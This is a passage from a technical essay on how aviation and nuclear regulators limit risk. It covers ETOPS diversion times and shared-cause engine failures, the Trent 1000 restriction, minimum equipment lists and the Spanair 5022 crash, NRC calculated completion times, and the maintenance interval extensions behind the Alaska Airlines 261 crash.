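The calculation is pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that every diversion takes the full time allowed, but a twin spends much of its flight closer to an airport than the limit requires.

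Because the rate is squared, it affects the risk more than the distance does. A rate of 0.05 with a two-hour limit carries about four times the risk of a rate of 0.02 with a three-hour limit. This helps explain why the FAA asks for a list of fixes as well as a rate of 0.05 for the shorter routes.

The FAA used the same reasoning to go beyond 180 minutes. Its risk index multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the failure rate. If the rate falls by half, the aircraft can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk, so a 12-hour diversion at 0.01 matches a three-hour diversion at 0.02. The FAA concluded that, for engines this reliable, separate failures no longer needed to limit the diversion time, and that another constraint, such as the fire suppression system, would limit it instead. European authorities were more cautious and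 proposed a sliding scale, from 0.014 for three hours down to 0.01 for ten.

### Failures with a shared cause

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the two engines fail independently. The two engines on an aircraft usually have the same design, and they always burn fuel from the same delivery and fly through the same weather. The FAA called loss of thrust from shared causes, from one failure leading to another, and from running out of fuel "the biggest threat to long-range operational safety".

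Its examples show that the number of engines can matter little. An Eastern Airlines Lockheed L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had incorrectly installed a small part, the magnetic chip detector, on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel because too little had been loaded, and in 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out because of a leak its crew had not recognised. Both crews glided to a landing.

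Even a small share of such cases can dominate the risk. Suppose that one shutdown in every thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of losing both engines this way on an eight-hour flight is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 17 times the chance of losing both to independent failures. (Defense Daily made the same comparison but printed a ratio of 1,668, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) With 1,000 such flights a day, independent failures would stop both engines about once in 140 years, and shared causes about once in nine years.

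Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the risk of two independent shutdowns to a quarter, but it only halves the risk of a shared cause stopping both engines, unless shared causes also become rarer. A shorter diversion limit may not reduce the shared risk at all, because a crew that loses both engines at once needs an airport within gliding distance.

The useful controls are therefore those that address a specific cause that could make both engines fail. Having a different mechanic work on each engine makes it less likely that one person's mistake affects both. After the two fuel cases, the FAA required new designs to warn the crew of a fuel shortage while they can still reach a diversion airport. Neither control changes the ordinary failure rate of an engine, and both cover only causes that somebody has already thought of, often because an aircraft nearly crashed.

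### What the record shows

Twin-engine aircraft made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA found that their engine shutdown rate fell over the same period to less than half that of the 1980s. Before the programme began, the agency had thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was usually 0.01 or lower.

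The FAA gives the programme much of the credit. To keep their aircraft eligible, manufacturers had to find out why engines stopped in service and correct the causes, and airlines had to improve their maintenance. The FAA's view is plausible, because airlines could lose their ocean routes if a manufacturer's engine missed the target. But engines were improving before 1985, which is why airlines asked for the extension. Operators of aircraft with three or four engines also pointed out that they had flown long routes safely for 35 years without such rules.

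Nobody ran a comparison that could separate the two explanations, such as flying the same engines over the same oceans without the controls. The FAA believes the programme also improved engines on larger aircraft. If it did, those aircraft are not a clean comparison either. Most likely, better engines made the extension possible and the programme then improved them further.

The shutdown rate is also an imperfect measure because it does not count an engine that the crew throttles back to idle and leaves running. Defense Daily suggested that this could tempt crews to idle a troubled engine they would otherwise have shut down, which would keep the rate down but might let the damage get worse. The FAA requires airlines to report engines that do not deliver the desired thrust, so it should still learn of these events, but they do not affect the rate on which approval depends.

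The rate also doesn't show whether the protective controls work, because fuel reserves and open airports don't prevent engine failures. They help after something has gone wrong, and according to the task force's figures, only about a quarter of diversions result from engine trouble. About half have non-technical causes, such as a sick passenger.

### Approval without a service record: the Boeing 777

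Under the usual approval process, a new aircraft cannot fly the long routes until it has a service record, and airlines may not want to buy it until it can fly them. Boeing wanted approval for the 777 without that wait. In May 1994, the FAA issued special conditions for the aircraft (FAA, 2003).

Testing alone could not replace the missing hours. By the rule of thumb from the crane example, showing a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. One twin-engine test aircraft flying ten hours every day would need more than 20 years to reach that total.

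The FAA instead required the manufacturer to go through the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft and show that the new design did not have them. The manufacturer also had to test the aircraft and its maintenance procedures under realistic conditions, and record and correct every significant problem before certification. This tracking continued after the aircraft entered service.

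The present rules require flight tests that include maximum-length diversions on one engine, at least two of them at the highest thrust the engine is allowed to sustain, and landings at the kind of airport a crew might have to use. They also require a separate ground test, after which engineers take the engine apart and look for wear. If the world fleet already has at least 15,000 engine-hours of service, the manufacturer can replace the demonstration flights with a more limited flight test of a diversion on one engine with other important systems failed. The manufacturer must still meet the other requirements, including the ground test.

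This method can catch known kinds of fault, but a new kind may appear only in service. EASA guidance therefore allows an approval given without service experience to be withdrawn immediately after a single serious event. For lesser problems, the manufacturer must have an agreed plan within 30 days.

### A limit cut back: the Trent 1000 in 2018

By 2018 the FAA allowed the twin-engine Boeing 787 to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. That April it cut the limit to 140 minutes for aircraft with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Those engines powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet, according to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

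The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes the fault. Over the previous year, several of these engines had failed because of broken blades or seals, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that at high thrust and at certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow made one row of compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency. The vibration gradually weakened the metal until a blade could break.

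On an ordinary flight this might stop one engine. But when a twin loses an engine in cruise, the crew normally raises the other to its maximum continuous thrust and may keep it there until landing. The first failure would put the second engine, whose blades might already be cracked, into the condition that damaged them, so a second failure was no longer independent of the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that high thrust made the remaining engine 100 times more likely to fail in any hour. At a normal rate of 0.01 failures per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight with a 330-minute diversion would rise from 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷. Cutting the diversion to 140 minutes would lower it to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. The real benefit of a shorter diversion was probably larger, because the damage built up with time, so the last hours of a long diversion would have been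 the most dangerous.

The FAA also limited the weight of some of the aircraft when they left the 60-minute zone, with lower limits for warm air and forecast icing. A lighter aircraft needs less thrust to keep flying on one engine, so this control probably reduced the vibration itself, while the shorter time limit shortened exposure to it.

Regulators had foreseen that the failure of one engine could lead to the failure of the other, but they had not foreseen this particular vibration. In 2003 the FAA gave the example of a worn second engine failing under higher power, and the European guidance tells manufacturers to consider the added stress on the remaining engine. The flights stayed inside the certified envelope, but the 330-minute approval had gone beyond what anyone understood about the engine.

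Once the cause was known, the FAA judged the danger serious enough to act without first inviting public comment, and it gave operators three days to change their flight manuals. It called the directive an interim measure while Rolls-Royce developed a modification. In January 2019, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019) placed a similar limit on 787-8s with other versions of the engine.

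## Running for a limited time with safety equipment out of service: airliners and nuclear plants

The FAA's limits on the Boeing 787 shortened the time a crew might have to rely on one engine. Airlines and nuclear plants face similar time limits when safety equipment breaks. They may keep operating without it for hours, days or months, but then they must repair it or stop. Most of the danger comes from a second event, such as the failure of the backup, and a second event is less likely in a week than in a year. Engineers call the time spent operating without the equipment the exposure time.

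### What an airliner may leave broken

Aviation authorities approve a master minimum equipment list for each type of airliner, which sets out which equipment may be out of service at departure and on what conditions. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work.

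An aircraft that flies under the list may fall short of a design or operating rule. EASA accepts this if there is appropriate mitigation, usually in the form of procedures. Lists mark operating procedures for pilots with an (O) and maintenance procedures for mechanics with an (M). On the MD-82, a twin-engine jet of the 1980s, pilots could fly without the system that calculates engine thrust limits if they worked out the limits themselves and entered them by hand. Mechanics could leave the parking brake indicator broken if they first checked that two other systems, including the take-off warning, worked.

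The list also sets a deadline for the repair. Bentley (2017), writing for an aviation training company, explains that the count starts the day after discovery, so an airline that finds a category B fault on Monday has until the end of Thursday. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes a backup is out of service, the main system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft flies ten hours a day.

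| Category | Time allowed for repair | Chance that the main system fails in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A | As stated for the item, in days, flights or flight hours | Varies |
| B | 3 days | 0.03% |
| C | 10 days | 0.1% |
| D | 120 days | 1.2% |

These deadlines are easy to apply at an airport gate because nobody has to calculate the risk for a particular aircraft that day. They also depend on the mechanic correctly identifying what is broken.

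### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people on board taxied out at Madrid for a flight to Gran Canaria. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), from Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC), describes how the pilots noticed that the outside air temperature probe was reading far too high. The reading eventually reached 104 °C. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it in flight and should switch off on the ground, was running. The crew returned to the stand.

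The mechanics consulted the minimum equipment list but not the maintenance manual. Item 30.8 let the aircraft fly for up to ten days with the heater out of service, provided that no icing was known or forecast on the route. It was a clear day and about 28 °C. The mechanics opened the circuit breaker that powers the heater, recorded the fault for later repair and released the aircraft. The airline had a spare aircraft ready, but the captain decided not to use it.

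As they prepared to leave for the second time, the pilots did not extend the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wing enough lift at take-off speed. They did not notice the mistake during several checklists. The take-off warning alarm should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it did not. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 154 people.

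The CIAIAC attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who set up the aircraft wrongly and did not recognise the stall. It listed the silent alarm as a contributing factor.

The icing condition made sense for the fault that item 30.8 was written for, a heater that fails to heat, because the probe does not need heating in warm, dry air. But the mechanics were dealing with a heater that ran when it should have been off. The cause was somewhere in the circuits that switch equipment between its ground and flight settings, and opening the breaker stopped the heating without fixing the fault.

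Mechanics with a delayed aircraft full of passengers were in a poor position to decide whether the item applied, and experts later disagreed about it. The FAA, Boeing and Spain's aviation safety agency held that a heater is not "inoperative" if it still heats, while the CIAIAC thought it could be if it ran at the wrong time.

The breaker also powered a panel that the automatic throttle needs for take-off. The mechanics do not seem to have realised this, and its label did not mention it. The co-pilot kept wondering whether the automatic throttle would work, and the investigators concluded that this distracted him from his other duties. The precaution had therefore created a small new problem while the crew needed to concentrate on their checks.

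### One relay, two systems

The heater and the take-off warning share an electrically operated switch called relay R2-5. On the ground, current through the relay's coil should move its contacts to turn the heater off and enable the warning. If the whole relay stayed in its flight position, the heater would run on the ground and the warning would not work, which matches the two faults at Madrid.

Several pieces of evidence make this explanation plausible. Boeing had 90 valid reports of the probe heating on the ground between 2000 and 2008, and airlines traced the fault to this relay in 72 of them. When investigators cut the relay's power on a similar aircraft, the probe heated and the alarm failed. In June 2007, an MD-83 also took off wrongly configured from Lanzarote, Spain, and later landed safely. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) records that the breaker for that aircraft's "left ground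 control relay" was found tripped the day before the flight. On the MD-82, the breaker with that name powers R2-5.

But the relay from flight 5022 survived the crash, and laboratory tests did not support the theory. The heater's contacts had fused together at some point and separated again, which would explain why the heating came and went. When engineers clamped one pair of contacts shut, however, the other pairs still moved normally, so fused heater contacts would have left the alarm working.

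A dead coil or a loss of power would have disabled both systems. The coil worked when engineers tested it. A loss of power would have made the two engines idle at speeds about 15% apart, but the flight recorder showed them idling at similar speeds. The alarm may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a broken wire or a faulty switch on the throttles, but the crash and fire destroyed too much for anyone to check.

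The investigators could not reliably establish a link between the two faults or the reason the alarm failed. A test on a similar aircraft showed that opening the breaker had not disabled the alarm.

In a letter published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a reader disputed this, arguing that the heater could have run on the ground only if the relay was in flight mode, which would also have switched off the alarm. The reader overlooked the finding that one pair of the relay's contacts can stick while the others move. Spain's professional college of pilots (COPAC) also objected to the official report, and published *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) to correct points that it thought led readers to misinterpret the conclusions.

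Testing the alarm before departure would have had a good chance of revealing the fault, whatever its cause. The manufacturer had recommended a test before every flight since 1987, when another MD-82 crashed at Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Spanair required one only before the first flight of the day. The flight recorder showed six episodes of probe heating in three days, none before a day's first flight, so the daily test could have missed even a fault that disabled both systems.

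EASA made the test compulsory before every flight in October 2008, and the FAA recommended it a week later. The CIAIAC also asked the FAA to add the test to the items on the probe and its heater, as the parking brake item already required it.

The ten-day repair limit gave the passengers no protection. The aircraft crashed about half an hour after the mechanics deferred the repair.

### Fixed repair times at nuclear plants

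American nuclear plants have a similar system, but the deadlines are often tighter and some plants may calculate their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches technical specifications to each reactor's licence. These list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and set the completion time, which is how long operators have to restore equipment that is out of service.

Reactors usually have at least two sets of equipment, called trains, for each important safety function. NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to the rules for running with safety equipment out of service, gives an example in which one train has failed. The operators have seven days to repair it. If they miss the deadline, they must shut down the reactor within six hours and bring it to a colder, safer state within 36 hours.

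During those seven days, the plant can still cool the reactor or perform whatever other safety function is affected, but it may have lost its backup. The NRC normally requires safety systems to withstand any single failure, but it suspends that requirement during the time allowed for repairs. It based the original completion times on operating experience, some risk analysis and engineering judgement.

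A fixed time limit is simple to enforce but does not reflect the state of the rest of the plant. Seven days without a pump may be safe when everything else works, but much less safe when a backup generator is also under repair. Shutting down the plant also costs money and carries some risk.

### Calculating the allowed time

Plants can therefore apply for permission to use calculated completion times. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the method in *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012), usually known as NEI 06-09. The plant needs a computer model that combines equipment failure rates with the chances of fires, floods and other events. The model estimates the core damage frequency, the yearly chance of serious damage to the reactor's fuel, and how much it rises when a given piece of equipment is out of service.

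The extra risk from one outage may not exceed 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The allowed time follows from that:

allowed time (in years) = 10⁻⁵ ÷ increase in core damage frequency (per year)

Whatever the result, the allowed time cannot exceed 30 days. Operators must also take risk management actions once the accumulated extra risk reaches 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the limit. They might postpone other risky work, speed up the repair, or put the plant in a safer configuration.

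If a pump fails and the core damage frequency rises by 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, dividing 10⁻⁵ by 5 × 10⁻⁴ gives a limit of 0.02 years, or 7.3 days. The risk management actions are due after 0.73 days, or about 17½ hours. Both periods start when the pump goes out of service, so the calculated limit would give a plant with a fixed limit of seven days only about seven more hours.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Actions due after | Allowed time |
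|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 days | 30 days (the formula gives 36.5) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 days | 18.3 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 days | 7.3 days |
| 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.41 days | 4.1 days |

In the last row, a plant with a fixed limit of seven days could still use all seven, because the calculated time is an alternative to the fixed limit.

A parallel limit covers large early releases, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave. The extra probability of such a release may not exceed 10⁻⁶, and the plant must take action at 10⁻⁷. The shorter of the two allowed times applies. If the failed pump also raised the frequency of large early releases by 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the plant would have 4.6 days instead of 7.3.

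The deadline moves when the state of the plant changes. Suppose the first failure adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which allows 18.3 days, and on day 10 a second failure brings the total increase to 9 × 10⁻⁴. By then the plant has used 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of its limit. At the new rate it will use the rest in 1.8 days, so the new deadline is day 11.8. Operators must recalculate the deadline before any planned change and at most 12 hours after an unplanned one.

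Operators also may not deliberately enter a state in which the total core damage frequency exceeds 10⁻³ a year, or the large early release frequency exceeds 10⁻⁴ a year, even for an hour. They also cannot calculate extra time once every train of a required system has failed. The NRC suspended its approval of an earlier version of the programme in 2016, mostly because of provisions for such failures.

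These limits apply to one outage at a time, and a plant may have several in a year. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) points out that any running total of risk needs a rule for when it resets to zero. Each reset lets the plant take the same amount of risk again. The NRC's safeguard is a periodic check that the programme as a whole adds less than 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the large early release frequency. A single outage that ran to the limit would use up a whole year's allowance.

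The NRC approved a revision of the programme in December 2023, according to TSTF (2024), the industry task force that drafts such changes. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for inspectors, still uses the two main figures, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, among its thresholds for judging a plant that fails to take the required actions.

This standard is looser than an equivalent level of safety, since the plant openly accepts a small extra risk. It improves on the airline lists by requiring someone to state how large that risk is.

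### When the risk estimate is wrong

A time limit restricts exposure to a risk but does not correct a mistaken estimate of it. If the pump's failure adds a risk of 5 × 10⁻³ a year, ten times the model's estimate, then 7.3 days of operation carry an extra risk of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵. The correct limit would have been about 17½ hours, when the plant would only just be starting its risk management actions. Calculated deadlines are particularly vulnerable to this problem because underestimating the risk also lengthens the time allowed.

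The inspectors' manual concedes the point. An underestimate, it warns, can "allow a high-risk configuration to persist unrecognized and uncompensated".

To make large errors less likely, the NRC requires outside experts to review a plant's model against an industry standard, and the model must match the plant as built and maintained. The NRC also argues that most uncertainties matter little here because they affect the risk estimates with and without the failed equipment in much the same way. That is true of an error that adds the same amount to both estimates, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But an error that makes both estimates a third of their true values also makes the difference a third of its true value, so the allowed time is three times as long as it should be. A model also cannot include damage that nobody has found, which was the problem at Davis-Besse,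 a reactor where the NRC allowed the operator to postpone an inspection.

The NRC also relies on limits that work even when the risk estimate is poor, such as the 30-day cap, although that cap is loose. If the model shows an increase of 10⁻⁴ a year but the true increase is 10⁻³, a plant that uses the full 30 days takes on an extra risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, eight times the intended limit.

A more useful rule covers unexplained failures. When a pump breaks unexpectedly, its twin may have the same defect. If engineers have not determined whether it does by the end of the fixed completion time, they must either add the higher chance of a shared failure to the calculation or take extra precautions. These precautions must support the remaining equipment that does the same job and, if practicable, reduce the chance that the plant will need that equipment.

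Spanair's mechanics had no such duty. Under their airline's manual, they were supposed to try to fix a fault before turning to the minimum equipment list, but European rules allowed them to go straight to the list. Spain's aviation safety agency thought that mechanics should identify the source of a fault first, while EASA saw no clear benefit in that. Even the nuclear rule might not have helped at Madrid, because it covers equipment that performs the same function, and a temperature probe and a take-off alarm do different jobs. The suspected link between them was a relay, and the mechanics did not know that both devices used it.

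The timing of the risk management actions is another weakness. While reviewing a draft of the method, NRC staff noted that with a 30-day allowance the actions would not be due for three days. The version now in use requires operators to act at the earliest appropriate time if they expect planned work to pass the threshold, but they can still wait after an unexpected failure.

Finally, inspectors can penalise a plant for a poor estimate. They multiply the true increase in core damage frequency by the hours of exposure, divide by the 8,760 hours in a year, and subtract the risk the plant calculated. Suppose a plant ran for 7.3 days after estimating the increase at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, when the correct figure was 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year. The true extra risk was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant underestimated it by 2 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC would normally rate this yellow, the second most serious of four colours. The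 penalty comes after the exposure, but it gives plants a reason to keep their risk models accurate.

Inspectors may lower the rating if the plant took precautions that its calculation had not already counted. The benefit of many precautions is hard to measure, so the manual groups them into four broad categories, such as greater awareness of the risk and shorter maintenance work. Precautions in one or two categories count as reducing the risk by a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude), and precautions in three or more count as reducing it by a factor of ten. This rule saves a great deal of analysis, but a plant can get full credit without anyone measuring how much its precautions reduced the risk.

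## Alaska Airlines flight 261: maintenance intervals lengthened without enough evidence

A maintenance interval limits how long a system may run before someone services a part or checks it for wear, whereas a repair deadline limits how long it may run after something has broken. Airlines want both to be long because aircraft earn no revenue while they are in the hangar. Between 1985 and 1996, Alaska Airlines lengthened two maintenance intervals for one mechanism in the tail of its MD-80 airliners. On 31 January 2000, that mechanism failed on flight 261, an MD-83 (a version of the MD-80), and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

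### A screw, a nut and no backup

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail that helps hold an aircraft's nose at the right angle. On the MD-83, a motor adjusts it by turning a steel screw through a fixed nut, which raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. The nut is made of a softer metal, aluminium bronze, so its threads gradually wear away. The threads are about 0.15 inch (3.8 mm) thick when new.

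The designers of this assembly, called a jackscrew, planned for several failures, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). A tube inside the screw could carry the load if the screw broke, and the nut had two separate threads in case one failed. But the two threads wear together, and the designers did not plan for losing both. The DC-8, an older airliner from the same manufacturer, had two jackscrews.

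The designers relied on spare strength and maintenance instead. New threads were about 15 times as strong as they needed to be. An FAA engineer testified that the agency did not treat wear as a type of failure in its safety analysis, because there was no data for calculating the failure rate of a wearing part. The engineer also said the agency presumed airlines would do the required maintenance.

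Two maintenance tasks therefore had to make up for the missing backup. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow the wear and, less often, did an end play check, which measured how loosely the screw fitted in the nut. The upper limit was 0.040 inch, at which about 22% of the thread thickness had worn away. The manufacturer introduced the check in 1967, after some nuts had worn several times faster than predicted.

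### How the intervals grew

| Year | Lubrication | Wear check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 flight hours | No change |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | No change |
| 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | No change |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |

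Several of these steps resulted from changes to the schedule of larger checks that included the jackscrew work. From 1988, Alaska greased the jackscrew at every eighth A check, a light routine inspection. When it moved A checks from every 125 flight hours to every 150 and then every 200, the lubrication interval rose from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then 1,600. Mechanics did the wear check at every second C check, a much heavier inspection, so the time between wear checks also grew whenever Alaska spaced C checks further apart.

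Alaska also switched from setting the intervals in flight hours to setting them in months, although a jackscrew wears only in use. By 1996 the airline was flying its MD-80s more intensively than in 1988, so lengthening the wear-check interval from 26 months to 30 added 15% in calendar time but nearly 50% in flight hours. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, Alaska was the only U.S. airline without a flight-hour limit for either task.

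### The evidence for each extension

The NTSB could not determine what evidence, if any, Alaska had presented for the longer lubrication intervals of 1988, 1991 and 1994. It also found no record of the justification for the 1988 change to the wear check, which would have needed FAA approval.

The 1996 lubrication change appeared better supported. The manufacturer had just raised its recommended interval from 600–900 flight hours to 3,600, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted this as justification. Alaska's new interval was well below that recommendation.

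But the recommendation itself had weak support. It came from an industry group, chaired by an FAA official, that had extended the C-check interval as a whole without analysing each task in the check. The group did not consider the earlier figure of 600–900 hours, and nobody consulted the manufacturer's design engineers or told them of the change. The chairman testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. Such data can show that a package of tasks works well overall, but they are weaker evidence about a single part that rarely causes trouble.

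In 1996, Alaska asked the FAA to approve a longer C-check interval, which would also lengthen the time between jackscrew wear checks. It gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40, and the FAA approved the change about a month later. Alaska had identified two other lubrication tasks that it thought should stay more frequent, but it did not consider the jackscrew's wear check separately. The new wear-check interval also exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours, depending on the edition of its guidance.

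Five aircraft is a small sample for finding a rare fault. If three jackscrews in a fleet of 40 were wearing too fast, a random sample of five would miss all three about two times in three. Mechanics also did not have to record wear measurements that were within the limit, so the records might not have shown even a bad trend. The NTSB objected that Alaska and the FAA had apparently treated a lack of recorded problems as sufficient evidence.

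Alaska does not seem to have added any compensating control for the jackscrew. Airlines flying twin-engine planes far from airports had to monitor their engines closely, but at Alaska one mechanic could grease a jackscrew and sign for the work without anyone inspecting it.

In December 1997 the airline also changed the grease. The manufacturer had not finished testing the new product and warned that some exposed parts might need greasing more often. After the crash, more than 50 laboratory wear tests showed that the new grease was not at fault. But when Alaska adopted it, nobody had shown that it would last for the longer interval.

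### How the two extensions interacted

With good lubrication, a nut was expected to wear about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would lose only about 0.01 inch between wear checks even on the 1996 schedule, so each extension could look harmless.

Without grease, test samples wore up to ten times faster. The NTSB calculated that the nut on flight 261 had worn by an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours since its last check. At that rate, a missed lubrication that left the threads dry for one interval would cause 0.006 inch of wear on the 1987 schedule and about 0.03 inch, or about five times as much, on the 1996 schedule.

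The wear check was supposed to catch that damage, but the other extension had postponed it. At the aircraft's last check, in September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector first measured 0.040 inch, exactly the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Alaska had no spare in stock, and the aircraft was due back in service within days. A lead mechanic on a later shift decided the reading was acceptable and ordered a new measurement. Five readings gave 0.033 inch, and the aircraft returned to service.

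Both results were within the limit, but the limit did not account for how long the nut would have to last until the next check. The manufacturer's manual for overhaul workshops addressed this by calling for a check every 1,000 flight hours if a jackscrew measured between 0.034 and 0.039 inch, but the manual that airlines used had no such rule.

The investigators assumed that the total wear had reached 0.133 inch when the threads gave way, nearly 9,000 flight hours after that check. If the wear had been steady, the next check would have given roughly these readings:

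| Time between wear checks | Reading at the next check |
|---|---|
| 5,000 hours (Alaska, 1985) | 0.09 inch |
| 6,400 hours (Alaska, 1988) | 0.10 inch |
| 7,200 hours (manufacturer's limit) | 0.11 inch |
| 9,550 hours (Alaska, 1996) | None, because the threads fail first |

The wear may well have been uneven, and the measurement was unreliable. Some of Alaska's in-house tools gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low, and a mechanic who loaded the tool in the wrong direction could get a reading near zero. But an ordinary measurement error is unlikely to have hidden a gap more than twice the limit. Alaska's next scheduled check was in March 2000, two months after the crash.

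### The accident

Flight 261 left Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for San Francisco and Seattle. As it climbed through 23,400 feet, the worn nut jammed on the screw and the stabilizer stopped moving. The pilots could still control the aircraft, and their checklists did not tell them to land at the nearest airport. They flew on for more than two hours, then decided to divert to Los Angeles.

When the pilots tried the stabilizer's motor again, the jam broke free and the aircraft dived from about 31,000 feet before they recovered. A stop at the bottom of the screw caught against the nut and held the stabilizer in place for about ten minutes. Then the tube inside the screw broke, and the aircraft went into a second dive that was impossible to recover from.

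A recovery ship brought up the screw with strips of the nut's thread wrapped around it. About 90% of the thread's thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off, and investigators found no effective grease where the screw and nut met.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was a loss of pitch control after the threads failed, and attributed the excessive wear to Alaska's insufficient lubrication. It listed both longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of a fail-safe mechanism as contributing factors. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that the board also found "widespread systemic deficiencies" in the airline's maintenance programmes. In November 1999, the head of the FAA office that oversaw Alaska had warned headquarters that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of an accident at the airline.

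### Long intervals or poor work?

There is good evidence that the quality of the greasing mattered more than the interval in starting the damage. All of Alaska's MD-80s followed the same lubrication schedule, but the NTSB found only three jackscrews that had worn unusually fast. It concluded that proper lubrication lasted the full eight months.

The mechanic who last greased the accident aircraft's jackscrew said the task took about an hour. Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated that it required about 4.5 hours of work. When asked how he judged when to stop pumping in grease, the mechanic said he didn't. About 40% of the other grease fittings covered by the same task contained dry or partly dry grease. The mechanic had also worked on one of the other two fast-wearing jackscrews.

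Figures from other airlines support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A 1991 survey by the manufacturer found no sign that longer greasing intervals meant faster wear. Airlines greased their DC-9s, which have the same kind of jackscrew, every 1,329 hours on average and their MD-80s every 804, yet the DC-9 nuts wore slightly more slowly. According to the NTSB, at least one airline before the crash greased its DC-9s only every 2,530 hours, almost as rarely as Alaska greased its MD-80s. Severe wear was uncommon even among jackscrews sent for overhaul. Of the 214 that reached Boeing's contractor from 1996 to 1999, 13 had a recorded reading of 0.045 inch or more.

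These figures suggest that a long interval can work when mechanics do the job well, but they do not show how much protection is left when someone does it badly. With lubrication every 500 hours, the accident aircraft would have been greased about 17 times after its last wear check, rather than the three times it was on Alaska's schedule. That would have given other mechanics many chances to make up for one person's poor work.

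The FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS* describes the passage that carries grease into the nut as plugged with dry residue. If it had been blocked for long, more frequent lubrication would have helped less, because grease pumped into the fitting would not have reached the threads. However, mechanics were also supposed to brush grease onto the screw.

The case against lengthening the interval between wear checks is stronger because it does not depend on why the nut was wearing. In July 1999, Delta Air Lines recorded a wear measurement of 0.075 inch on one of its aircraft, nearly twice the limit, and replaced the jackscrew. The NTSB calculated that even if Alaska had checked only as often as the manufacturer's maximum interval required, a check would have been due at least 1,800 flight hours before the accident.

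### Shorter intervals and a second nut

Less than two weeks after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to grease these jackscrews every 650 flight hours and check their wear every 2,000. Mechanics also had to look for metal shavings at each lubrication. From August 2000, airlines had to report their wear measurements to the manufacturer.

The NTSB doubted that even checks every 2,000 hours were frequent enough. Hawaiian Airlines had greased a DC-9's jackscrew every 1,000 hours, but it still exceeded the wear limit after about 2,600 hours, apparently because blasting grit got into the grease. The FAA replied that shavings would reveal such fast wear earlier, and that the threads would still be strong enough at the next check.

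The board recommended that an inspector sign off each lubrication. It also recommended larger access panels, because a mechanic's hand blocked the view through the existing ones. For any change to a critical maintenance task, including its interval, the board wanted supporting technical data and agreement from the FAA's certification engineers before a local inspector could approve the change.

Finally, the board asked the FAA to require a fail-safe mechanism on existing aircraft if practicable, and to stop certifying new stabilizer systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Nook Industries, which makes jackscrews for uses outside aviation, already had one solution, a second nut that carries no load unless the first nut's threads shear off. The gap between the two nuts narrows as the first one wears, so mechanics can also use the gap to measure wear.

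## Davis-Besse: a reactor allowed to postpone an inspection in return for extra precautions

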